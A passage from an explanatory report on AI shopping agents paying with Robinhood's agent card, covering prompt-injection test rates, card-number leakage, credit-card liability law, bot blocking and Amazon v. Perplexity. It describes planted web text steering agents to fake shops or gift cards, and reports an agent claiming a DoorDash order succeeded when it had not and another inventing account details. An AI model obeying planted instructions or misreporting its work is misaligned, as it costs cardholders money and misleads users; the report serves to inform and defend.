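Anthropic has released other models since Opus 5. According to a review of a September system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, these two models have improved resistance to planted instructions.

The rates in the table come from different tests, so they don't show whether Claude or GPT is safer. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, Opus 5 could have a true rate as high as 2.3% and still show no successful attacks about one time in twenty. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker from the same program it used for the test, so new kinds of attack might work more often.

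The safeguards matter as well as the model. Anthropic's safeguards are part of its own browser product, so a Robinhood customer who runs a Claude model through OpenClaw may not get them.

For an ordinary shopper, fake shops are probably a greater danger than hidden instructions. The best models now resist nearly all hidden instructions in these tests, while small but recent models still paid at a substantial share of the scam sites. A fake shop can trick an agent simply by looking like a real one, without any hidden instructions.

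Better payment technology doesn't remove the problem either. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digitally signed records, called mandates, to show what a customer has authorized. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on AP2, points out that the signatures protect the payment but not the reasoning that led to it. If planted text causes the agent to choose the wrong shoes, the system can still produce a valid mandate for them.

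Google has since revised the protocol. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv (2026) examined version 0.2 using a test system built for the study, because no complete public version was available. She demonstrated attacks for all eight threats she rated high risk, and defenses against them. She concluded that a valid signature alone does not ensure that a purchase is what the customer intended.

### What does a small rate mean over many purchases?

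A success rate of 0.21% sounds negligible, but it applies to each attack. If every attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A single attack on GPT-6 Astra has a 0.21% chance of succeeding. If attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 19% (1 − 0.9979^100). For GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attack has a 3.77% chance of succeeding, and the chance of at least one success in 100 is about 98%.

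Here *n* is the number of attacks, not purchases. Most shop pages presumably contain no hidden instructions. If GPT-6 Astra met one attack in every 100 purchases, a customer who made 100 purchases would face a risk of about 0.21%, not 19%. OpenAI's test doesn't measure how common such attacks are on real shopping sites, so nobody can calculate a cardholder's yearly risk from its result.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An agent that resists a piece of text once will probably resist it again, so repeating the same failed attack adds less risk than the formula suggests. But attackers can also learn which wording works and put it on many pages, where it may trick the agents of thousands of customers if those agents run on the same model.

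Some published rates already account for repeated attempts. Gray Swan's 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 is the attack success rate after 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, this would be about 0.13% per attempt. Using 2.0% in the formula as the rate for a single attempt would greatly overstate the risk.

### The card number passes through the agent

A successful attack could also expose the card, because Robinhood gives the agent the full card number to fill in a shop's payment form. Claude and ChatGPT run on their providers' servers, so the number normally reaches Anthropic or OpenAI as part of the conversation. An agent that works from screenshots may also send the provider a picture of the completed form. If a customer's OpenClaw agent uses an outside company's model, that company will normally receive the number too.

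The number could then leak from several places. The provider may store the conversation, and the agent may keep a log on the customer's computer. The agent could also send the number to other connected services by mistake or because it followed a planted instruction. A thief could use a leaked number repeatedly, because it isn't restricted to one purchase.

Wu and colleagues found that when the customer's instruction contained a password, a code or a recovery phrase, the agents never submitted it to a scam site. However, they tested only fraudulent websites, not planted instructions, and an agent's caution doesn't protect a card number stored in a provider's records.

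A leaked agent card should do much less harm than a leaked primary card. Suppose a customer has $8,000 of available credit and an agent card with a $500 monthly limit. A thief with the primary card's number could try to spend the full $8,000, although the bank's fraud checks might stop some charges. With the agent card's number, the thief could spend $500, or perhaps $1,000 if the limit resets at the end of the month. A leak from the agent shouldn't expose the full $8,000 unless the customer has also given the agent the primary card's number.

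Recovery is also easier because the customer can delete the agent card and create another while the primary card keeps working for groceries and subscriptions. Replacing a leaked primary card usually means waiting for a new one and updating the number at every shop that has it on file.

A customer who relies on manual approval and sets no monthly limit may have less protection. If Robinhood asks for approval only when the agent requests the card number, a thief who already has the number could spend up to the available credit.

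Theft from an agent card may also be harder to recognize. Cardholders normally spot fraud when they see an unfamiliar shop on their statement, but an agent may legitimately buy from shops the customer has never heard of. Using the card for only one or two errands at a time makes a strange charge easier to spot. The customer can also check each charge against the agent's conversation, which should show the shop and the intended price.

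## Who pays if the agent buys the wrong thing?

If an agent buys the wrong shoes, the customer will probably have to pay for them or send them back. If a thief uses the agent card's number, the customer should owe nothing. The law is least clear when the agent had permission to shop but broke the customer's instructions, for example by paying $480 when the limit was $300.

### What the customer agrees to

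Under the terms at the end of Robinhood's support article, a customer who submits instructions through an outside agent authorizes that agent to make transactions and is "solely responsible" for those "pursuant to such instructions". Robinhood also points out that customers can approve every purchase and that turning approval off is their own decision.

A customer who asked for shoes under $300 could argue that a $480 purchase wasn't made "pursuant to such instructions." But the next sentence makes the customer solely responsible for "each transaction" without that condition, and Robinhood would presumably rely on it.

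The customer owes the money to the bank under a separate contract. Coastal Community Bank's *Robinhood Gold Visa Cardholder Agreement* (2025) requires customers to repay purchases by "other people" they have allowed to use the card, even if those people exceed their permission. The agreement doesn't mention AI agents, and the bank last updated it in December 2025, five months before the agent card launched. The bank could argue that an agent is like a friend who borrows the card, while the customer could answer that software isn't "people".

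The agreement also restricts the card to personal, family or household purchases. The small business owner in Robinhood's launch examples might therefore break the agreement by having the agent buy business supplies.

These terms can't override federal law, and the agreement provides that the law prevails in a conflict. But a customer may have to argue that point in private, because either side can send most disputes to an arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association. The customer can't join a class action but can still go to small claims court. Customers can reject the arbitration terms only by mailing a signed notice within 30 days of opening the account, so the deadline had passed for most Gold cardholders when the agent card launched.

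### What federal law guarantees

Regulation Z, the main federal rule on credit cards, limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorized use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the rule with an official commentary. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a purchase is unauthorized if it meets all of these conditions:

- A person other than the cardholder used the card.
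- That person had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use it.
- The cardholder received no benefit.

Actual authority is the permission the customer gave, such as "buy these shoes for less than $300". Implied authority covers the steps that naturally go with it, such as paying for delivery. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider could reasonably conclude from the customer's behavior. A shop that receives a valid card number with the customer's name and address can't know about the $300 limit.

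The cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, and the bank has to prove that a purchase was authorized. According to the commentary, the bank can't charge the cardholder anything when someone without authority orders online using only the card number and other details printed on the card. Agents normally pay this way, so a customer who disputes the $480 purchase as unauthorized will generally owe either all of it or nothing.

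The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) cites a Connecticut case on the benefit condition, in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. The court held that he had benefited and so couldn't claim unauthorized use. A customer who keeps the $480 shoes probably couldn't claim it either.

Regulation Z also lets customers dispute billing errors. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, these include unauthorized charges and charges for goods that the customer did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. Late delivery, the wrong quantity and the wrong product all count as billing errors, but poor quality doesn't if the customer accepted the goods.

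A billing dispute works like this:

1. The customer writes to the bank within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. For the Gold Card, an email to Robinhood Credit with the subject line "DISPUTE" is enough.
2. The bank acknowledges the dispute within 30 days.
3. The bank investigates, then corrects the error or explains why it found none. It has two full billing cycles to do this, and never more than 90 days.

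Meanwhile, the customer doesn't have to pay the disputed amount, and the bank can't report it as overdue. But under the cardholder agreement, the bank doesn't have to investigate a billing error that the customer reports only in the app. The separate limit on liability for unauthorized use applies even if the customer never writes to the bank.

Cardholders can also refuse to pay the bank when they have a valid claim against the shop, but they must first try to settle with the shop. The purchase must also cost more than $50 and take place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* leaves it to state law to decide where an internet purchase takes place. This right covers only the part of the purchase the cardholder hasn't yet paid off, so someone who automatically pays the full balance every month could soon lose it. Cardholders can still dispute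 a billing error after paying.

Visa protects cardholders more than the law does. Under its zero-liability policy, they normally owe nothing for unauthorized purchases, online or in person. Its rules also let the customer's bank take the money back from the shop's bank, which is called a chargeback. The shop can contest this with evidence such as an order confirmation. Grounds for a chargeback include fraud, a wrong amount, and goods that never arrived or did not match their description. None of these covers an agent that ordered the wrong thing from an honest shop.

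### Does breaking an instruction make a purchase unauthorized?

The official commentary on Regulation Z gives the bank its best argument. A cardholder who lets someone, such as a relative or coworker, use the card is liable if that person exceeds the permission, unless the cardholder has already told the bank that the person may no longer use the card. A father who lends his daughter a card for gas therefore also owes the bank for a jacket she buys with it.

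*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to software. Goodwin calls the question of whether the customer or the bank pays "largely settled", because people who give payment credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what follows. The firm is more cautious about credit cards, writing only that the authority test "arguably" covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

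The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, is less confident, calling it "at best, unclear" whether letting an AI agent make purchases gives the agent authority under Regulation Z. Banks would benefit if every such purchase counted as authorized, so their own trade group's doubt carries some weight. *Shoppers Paradise or Nightmare*, from another law firm, Baird Holm, also treats purchases beyond the customer's limits as an open question.

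Part of the uncertainty is whether software can legally be an agent. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, both sides must agree to the relationship. The bankers' association notes that this assumes the agent is a person or business able to understand its duties. Claude may not qualify, and if it doesn't, a customer could argue that Claude never had legal authority to use the card.

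That argument could backfire, because Regulation Z defines unauthorized use as use by *a person* other than the cardholder. If Claude is only a tool, the cardholder may have made the purchase, just as shoppers do when their browser fills in a form incorrectly and they order the wrong item.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, supports treating the software as a tool. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Such a program can form a contract even if nobody has read the terms. The drafters wrote in their comments that people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use, though they expected that courts might have to reconsider if programs became autonomous.

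Customers have a better argument based on the purpose of the rule. The father in the example can judge whether to trust his daughter and can ask her to repay him. A customer can't get $180 back from Claude and is much less able to predict its mistakes. The bank and the shop are also better able to spread the cost of occasional errors. These are good reasons for changing the rule, but a court might not think they justify departing from the commentary.

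Some legal scholars think existing safeguards are adequate. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) considers an agent that tries to buy a $24 million book, but the user's card company declines the charge because it exceeds her credit limit. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly concludes that current practices "appear robust" against agents that make unwanted purchases. But a credit limit blocks only very expensive mistakes, not a $480 pair of shoes. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by contrast, finds it uncertain how agency law will adapt to autonomous software.

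Regulators have not settled who pays. In August 2025, the CFPB asked for comments on who can act as a consumer's "representative", but that was for a rule on sharing financial data. *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, urged the agency to clarify that using an agent does not waive all of a consumer's rights to correct errors under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers. In August, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) told members of Congress that consumer law applies whether or not a company uses AI, and asked them to watch how that law is applied to agents.

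As of November 2026, regulators had not applied the authority test to AI agents, according to Chargeflow (2026), a company that helps shops fight chargebacks. No known court ruling covers a purchase like the $480 shoes. Pizzolato (2026) wrote in *Robinhood's bet on agentic trading and purchasing is 'wake-up call' for banks* that Coastal and Visa did not respond when American Banker asked how they would handle liability if an agent misread a customer's intent.

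### Four purchases that go wrong

The table shows who would probably bear the loss in four cases, assuming the customer reports the problem promptly and did not approve the purchase in the app.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the wrong size for $280 | The customer, unless the shop accepts a return | Fairly settled |
| The agent pays $480 despite a $300 limit | The customer, unless the shop accepts a return | Unsettled |
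| A planted instruction sends the agent to a fake shop, which takes $280 and delivers nothing | The fake shop or its bank | Fairly settled |
| A thief uses the leaked card number | The shop or the customer's bank | Well settled |

#### The wrong size

If an agent with permission to buy shoes orders the wrong size and the shop sends that size, the shop has delivered as agreed. If the agent orders a size 10 and the shop sends an 11, the customer could dispute the charge as a billing error, using the order confirmation as evidence.

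Regulation Z also covers goods the customer did not accept. The CFPB's example is a customer who refuses a delivery because it doesn't match the contract, but these shoes do match. Goodwin still expects some customers to present a purchase they simply dislike as a failed delivery.

UETA might offer another way to cancel. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out that people can sometimes undo an automated purchase if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, and that a company can't remove this right in its terms. But the act covers errors a person makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shop's checkout system, and it isn't clear that a mistake by the customer's own agent counts. Most checkouts also show the order for review before payment, which probably gives the agent the required chance to correct an error.

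The shop's return policy will therefore usually matter more than the law. If the shop accepts returns, the mistake may cost only postage, but on a final sale it costs the full $280. Mistakes in travel bookings can be worse. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching every instruction, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags.

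#### The $480 shoes

The bank probably has the stronger case because of the commentary on people who exceed their permission, and the evidence would also tend to favor it. When a customer disputes a purchase as unauthorized, the CFPB suggests that the bank compare it with earlier purchases and check where the goods went. An ordinary shop sent these shoes to the customer's home, so both checks would point to an authorized purchase. The bank could add that the customer had set a $500 monthly limit.

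The bank may refund the customer anyway. Regulation Z sets only the minimum protection, and a bank can credit a disputed charge without investigating. It might decide that $480 isn't worth an argument with a good customer. If the bank then won a chargeback, the shop would bear the loss even though it had done nothing wrong. Shops with many chargebacks can also face penalties or lose the ability to take cards.

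A customer who wants to dispute the purchase shouldn't wear the shoes, since wearing them would look like accepting the purchase and benefiting from it. The customer should also tell the bank in writing that the agent is no longer allowed to use the card. Deleting the card in the app should stop new charges, but a written notice makes it clear when the permission ended.

A customer who manually approved the $480 charge would have almost no grounds to dispute it. Manual approval prevents some mistakes, but a mistaken purchase that the customer approves counts as their own decision.

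A purchase can also exceed the limit because the shop charges the wrong amount. If the checkout page showed $280 and the shop charged $480, the customer could dispute the amount without having to prove anything about the agent's authority.

#### A planted instruction

Suppose hidden text on a web page sends the agent to a fake shop that takes $280 and delivers nothing. The customer can dispute the charge because the goods never arrived, whether or not the agent had authority to buy them. The customer's bank can then seek the money from the fake shop's bank. If the fraudster has already emptied the account, that bank normally bears the loss.

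The money is harder to recover if a real shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered. For example, hidden text might cause the agent to buy a $280 gift card and send the code to a stranger. The customer would have to show that the purchase was unauthorized. The CFPB's commentary covers a transaction that a person "otherwise initiated" through fraud, which could include tricking an agent into placing an order. But the bank could argue that the customer's agent initiated the purchase and had permission to use the card.

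Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes a similar gap in British law, where a payment by a deceived agent may still be legally authorized even though the customer made no real decision. American cardholders may be somewhat better protected because of the fraud language in the commentary, but no known ruling applies that language to planted instructions.

If the agent sends money through a person-to-person payment service, the cardholder agreement treats the payment as a cash advance. Interest starts immediately, and the customer has no right to withhold payment over a dispute with a shop.

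#### A leaked card number

If a thief finds the card number in an agent's log and uses it, the thief has no authority from the customer and the customer gets no benefit, so the customer should owe nothing under either Regulation Z or Visa's policy. Carelessness isn't part of the definition of unauthorized use, so this should hold even if the bank argues that the customer caused the leak by giving the number to an AI agent.

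It is hard to show that the thief, rather than the agent, made the purchase. Delivery to an address the customer doesn't recognize would be strong evidence. For a digital purchase, such as a game or a gift card, the customer might need the agent's conversation history to show that the agent didn't place the order, although the bank still has the burden of proof.

The shop usually bears the loss from online card fraud, because Visa lets the customer's bank reverse the payment. If the shop used an extra identity check, such as a code sent by the bank, the customer's bank normally bears the loss.

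### Could the customer recover the money from the AI company?

A customer who has to pay for the $480 shoes might still have a claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers such claims a greater legal risk than disputes with banks, because no federal payment law settles them. The result would depend on what the customer asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist.

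A claim over a single pair of shoes would rarely be worth the effort. Participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association meeting suggested that customers might sue over a defective product, but doubted that many would over small amounts. Providers' terms also often limit their liability and require arbitration. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might refuse to enforce a term that puts all responsibility on the customer, but the customer would first have to bring the case.

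If a model makes the same mistake for thousands of people, class actions may follow. Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, and law professor David Hoffman discuss this possibility in the law firm Ballard Spahr's podcast *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026). Robinhood's cardholders have agreed not to bring class actions against the bank, so they would have to bring their claims against it individually.

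### Can Robinhood see what the customer asked for?

Robinhood has promised that its support staff can review a record of the customer's instruction, which would be very useful in the dispute over the $480 shoes if it is reliable. The law firm FBT Gibbons argues in *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* that who bears the loss will often depend on what each side can prove about the agent's authority.

The connection Robinhood describes doesn't obviously create such a record. The agent's program sends Robinhood's server a request for a particular function, such as fetching the card number, along with any details the function needs. An MCP server doesn't automatically receive the rest of the conversation.

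From its own systems, Robinhood could presumably keep a record of:

- which agent program connected, and when
- when the agent requested the card number
- whether the customer approved the purchase
- the shop, amount and time of the charge

For the shoes, this might show that the agent fetched the card number at 3:02 a.m. and that a $480 charge followed two minutes later, but it would not show the $300 limit.

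A technically minded customer could find out whether Robinhood makes the agent describe the purchase before it gets the card number, because an MCP server gives each connected agent a list of its functions and the details they require.

Robinhood's promise covers both trades and card payments but suits trades better. To buy shares, an agent has to send Robinhood an order naming the company and quantity, so Robinhood at least has a detailed record of what the agent requested. For a card purchase, the agent sends the order to the shop instead.

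Visa's rules might require better records. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that let customers order through AI agents to register with it, verify customers' instructions and keep records of them. It is unclear whether this applies to Robinhood, which supplies the card number but leaves the ordering to another company's agent.

The customer therefore probably has the best evidence and should keep the full conversation, including the original instruction and the agent's account of the purchase. A copy exported from Claude or ChatGPT is more convincing than a screenshot, which is easy to edit. The bank may ask for the conversation during an investigation. It can't reject a claim just because the customer refuses, but it can end the investigation if it has no other evidence that the charge was unauthorized.

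## Will shops let the agent buy?

A shop can turn the agent away before it reaches the payment page, even if the card is valid. The agent has to load the shop's website, log in if the shop requires it, get past any test for automated visitors, and sometimes wait while the customer confirms the payment. At the card's launch, Roberts said that persuading enough merchants to accept agents was one of the remaining obstacles. Several of Robinhood's examples also conflict with the sites' rules, and an agent that buys concert tickets could break federal law if it gets around certain controls.

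### From the front page to the payment

At many shops, the agent must first get past bot detection, which screens visitors for signs of automation. Shops use it partly to keep out programs that copy prices or test stolen card numbers. According to *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how websites can recognize AI agents, the screening software looks for suspicious patterns, sets hidden traps and gives visitors tests.

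An agent that runs on its provider's servers can look a lot like an attack. *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion piece in American Banker, notes that such agents work at machine speed and lack the device and habits that fraud systems use to recognize a shopper. An agent that runs in the customer's own browser at least has the customer's device and internet address.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often sites turn away automated visitors that openly identify themselves. Two such visitors went to the home pages of 555 businesses, and at 18.9% of the sites neither could read the page. The rate was 29.2% for retailers, 42.9% for travel companies and 8.0% for sports and venue sites. Some of these failures were timeouts and other technical problems, but 13.7% of sites actively challenged or refused both visitors.

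These were research programs from a small company, so Claude or ChatGPT might do better or worse. The researchers also looked more closely at four large companies. On the pages with the actual offers, three of them refused agents that identified themselves. An AI assistant could read all three sites when it worked in a person's ordinary browser and the person approved each step. An agent that identifies itself may therefore get less far than one that doesn't.

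Even an agent that gets into a store's site may not find the full price. In a test of 330 online stores, the simpler of the two visitors could work out the total with tax and shipping at only 18. It usually failed because the product and policy pages didn't give enough tax information. An agent told to spend less than $300 in total often has to start the checkout to find out whether an order is within that limit.

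The shop may require an account. The customer can log in beforehand, but the shop may later log them out or send a code to their phone. This is a particular problem for an agent that watches a price for weeks.

The agent may also encounter a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from computers. Some agents can solve these tests, but others refuse to. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that Claude's Chrome extension refused to solve one type of CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, and that OpenClaw refused once. Another agent, Skyvern, sometimes reloaded the page endlessly or tried to open an account with made-up details. If the customer is available, they can solve the CAPTCHA and let the agent continue.

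The shop may use a system called 3-D Secure to ask the card issuer to check who is paying. The issuer may then send the customer a code or ask for approval in an app. These checks are common in Europe and much rarer in the United States. Robinhood doesn't explain how they work with an agent card. If the code goes to the customer's phone, a purchase could stall overnight even if the customer has turned off manual approval.

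Finally, the issuer may decline the charge, for example because it exceeds the monthly limit. On Amazon, the order may still go through, because the *Conditions of Use* (2025) let the company charge any other valid payment method on the account if the selected one fails. An order that the agent card's limit should have blocked could therefore be charged to the customer's primary card, which is another reason to remove saved cards from an account the agent uses.

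### How often do agents complete a purchase?

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks at 144 real websites. The tasks included buying products, booking appointments and applying for jobs. Every model controlled a browser through OpenClaw, one of the agents Robinhood supports. Software blocked the final request before it reached the website, so the agents didn't buy anything.

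The paper, published in April 2026, gives separate shopping results for six of the models:

| Model | All 153 tasks | 16 shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 62% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 0% |

The best model completed about 10 of 16 shopping tasks. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. It did much worse on travel, completing about 2 of 13 tasks.

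The researchers examined 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures, some of which had more than one cause. Bot detection stopped the agent in eight cases, and it got stuck at a login or sign-up page in five. In four, it chose the wrong version of a product. In seven, it did most of the work but stopped before submitting. On a cosmetics site, for instance, it put the right kinds of products in the cart and went to checkout, but the run ended while it was typing the street address.

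An agent can also report success when it has failed. On the delivery site DoorDash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 concluded that its order was correct, but it had picked the wrong size of chicken nuggets and never submitted a valid order. A Robinhood customer should look for the shop's confirmation email instead of relying on the agent's report.

The test left out some obstacles a real customer would face. No issuer had to approve a payment, and the researchers excluded tasks with hard identity checks, such as mandatory phone codes. But each agent started with a fresh browser profile, which probably looked more suspicious to shops than a customer's own browser would.

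Speed matters for tickets and popular sneakers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically took about ten minutes per task, while people took about four and a half. An agent can shop while its user is asleep, but at that pace it could still lose the last pair to a person shopping at the same time.

These models date from early 2026 or before. Newer ones probably complete more purchases, since they should make fewer mistakes with forms and product versions. But they may still be unable to buy from a shop that doesn't want agents, especially if they refuse to solve CAPTCHAs.

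### Which of Robinhood's examples break a rule?

If an agent's purchase breaks the law, a regulator can seek penalties. If it breaks the shop's terms, the shop can cancel the order or close the customer's account. If the site blocks the agent, the customer usually just doesn't get the item.

| Robinhood's example | Is it illegal? | Does it break the site's terms? | Will the site block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
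| A dog toy on Amazon | Not in itself | Yes, if the agent doesn't identify itself or Amazon has told it to stay away | Amazon already blocks some agents |
| Presale concert tickets | Yes, if the agent gets around controls on ticket limits or the queue | Usually | Very likely |
| New sneakers | Probably not | Often | Likely for popular releases |
| A restaurant table | Probably not, if the customer keeps the table | Often | Possibly |

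#### The dog toy

Amazon has some of the most detailed rules. They cover any software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously for someone else. Every request an agent sends to Amazon's website must include the word "Agent" and the agent's name. The agent must not imitate human typing or complete a CAPTCHA, and it must leave if Amazon asks.

These rules apply to anyone who uses or allows an agent on Amazon, so both the customer and the agent's developer can break them. Amazon also reserves the right to cancel orders and close accounts. *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record kept by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, shows the same clause in the version of 5 May 2026. Robinhood gave its example of a dog toy from Amazon about three weeks later.

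Amazon has also used robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the automated visitors it doesn't want. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon had added to its list the agent ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages when a user asks a question. Programs can ignore the file, and it works only if the site knows what name to list. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reported that Amazon had no such name for Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, so it relied on its terms instead.

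#### Presale tickets

Robinhood suggests using the card to "secure presale seats when your favorite artist announces a local show." The relevant federal law, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, prohibits bypassing controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or to protect the order in which people buy. It covers concerts, plays, sports and similar events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

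The act doesn't ban software from buying tickets. An agent that waits in the online queue and buys two tickets when the limit is four should be within the law. It could break the law by opening a second account to get around the limit, or by defeating a CAPTCHA that protects the queue. The act has no exception for fans who want the tickets for themselves.

The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the act, and their best-known cases involve brokers who bought tickets in bulk for resale. A case against a fan who buys two tickets seems very unlikely. A canceled order is a more realistic risk, because ticket sellers' terms commonly prohibit all automated buying. Many presales also require a code or advance registration, which the customer would have to arrange first.

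#### Sneakers

The BOTS Act covers only event tickets. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed the Stopping Grinch Bots Act, a similar law for other goods, but Congress has not passed it. So an agent that buys one pair of shoes with its owner's card probably breaks no federal law aimed at buying bots.

Sneaker companies rely on their terms instead. Nike makes the Jordan 4, the shoe in Robinhood's example, and its terms have allowed it to cancel orders placed with automated software. Nike also sells some popular releases through a draw, where a fast agent has no advantage.

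Popular new releases rarely sell below list price on the first day, so an agent waiting for a price drop would more likely buy later, in a sale or from a reseller. Speed matters less by then, and shops have less reason to protect the product from bots.

#### A restaurant table

New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which took effect in 2025, prohibits outside services from listing, advertising or selling a restaurant's reservations without its written agreement. The legislature was responding to people who booked scarce tables, often with bots, and sold them. The act doesn't seem to apply to a customer whose agent books a table for the customer's own dinner. It would be much more likely to apply if the agent collected tables to sell. An AI company might also violate the act if it advertised tables at particular restaurants without their agreement.

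Booking platforms usually have stricter terms. They commonly restrict automated access and can close the accounts of people who break the rules. A restaurant may also charge the card if nobody turns up, so an agent that books "the moment a slot opens" should promptly tell the customer about the reservation.

### Where does Amazon v. Perplexity stand?

The main court case on shopping agents began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its Comet browser was shopping for a customer.

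Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's own computer, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. When the customer asks its assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued.

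The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order on 4 August. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. The judges concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, because the customer had used the assistant as a tool to do so. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

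The decision is narrow. The judges wrote that they had not created "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users. Robinhood's customers are therefore safer from hacking claims when they use a similar agent, but Amazon can still hold them to those terms, and they may be the ones in breach if they are the ones accessing the site.

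Where the agent runs could matter too. Comet runs on the customer's computer, while Muse runs on Meta's servers, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). A court could decide that Meta's servers, unlike Perplexity's, access Amazon. Robinhood's customers can use both kinds of agent.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. It also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, saying that what Perplexity told the judges was inconsistent with its own servers. This could matter a good deal because the judges based their decision on the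 facts they had about how Comet works.

Amazon can keep an agent out without winning the case. It began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse users saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's terms.

### Why do shops object?

Fraud is the most obvious reason for shops to refuse agents. American Banker, citing Visa, reports that malicious transactions started by bots rose 25% in six months, and 40% in the United States. Shops also worry about stolen data. *"You don't want rogue agents"* (Hong, 2026) describes a reported campaign in which three open-source AI agents broke into at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them.

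Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta says that it keeps them in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. In October, JPMorgan Chase cited a similar concern as a reason for blocking outside agents that try to log in to its customers' accounts. That policy covers access to bank accounts, not card purchases.

Ticket and sneaker sellers also want to stop scalpers, who use bots to buy scarce goods and resell them at higher prices. If bots buy up the stock, fans miss out and blame the seller. A shop can't easily tell a scalper's bot from a fan's agent, because both try to buy the moment the goods go on sale.

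Amazon also has a commercial reason. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot, and a customer who sends an agent doesn't see the advertisements. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalized pages and show customers products without considering their shopping history. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and critics quoted in Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* fear that the company uses its rules to hold back competitors.

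Advertising may still have some value when agents do the shopping. Li and colleagues found that agents often bought an inferior product once it appeared in a sponsored slot. But Amazon would lose the chance to interest the customer in other products, and advertisers may not want to pay to show ads to an agent.

Perplexity replies that an agent should have the same permissions as the customer who uses it, so a person who may log in and buy a dog toy should be free to let software do the clicking. EFF, a digital rights group, supported the argument that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. The appeals court worried that banning the assistant "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*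 (2026).

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works better for a company that presents itself as a store or delivery service than for a program that fills in a form on the customer's computer.

The customer's argument is strongest for ordinary goods, because Amazon gets paid for the dog toy whether the customer or the agent places the order. The argument is weaker for scarce goods, because agents that check a page every few seconds, day and night, can buy them before people do. Amazon's request that agents identify themselves is reasonable in both cases. But Amazon also asked Meta to remove it from Muse, which suggests that identification alone wouldn't have satisfied Amazon.

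### How could a shop recognize a legitimate agent?

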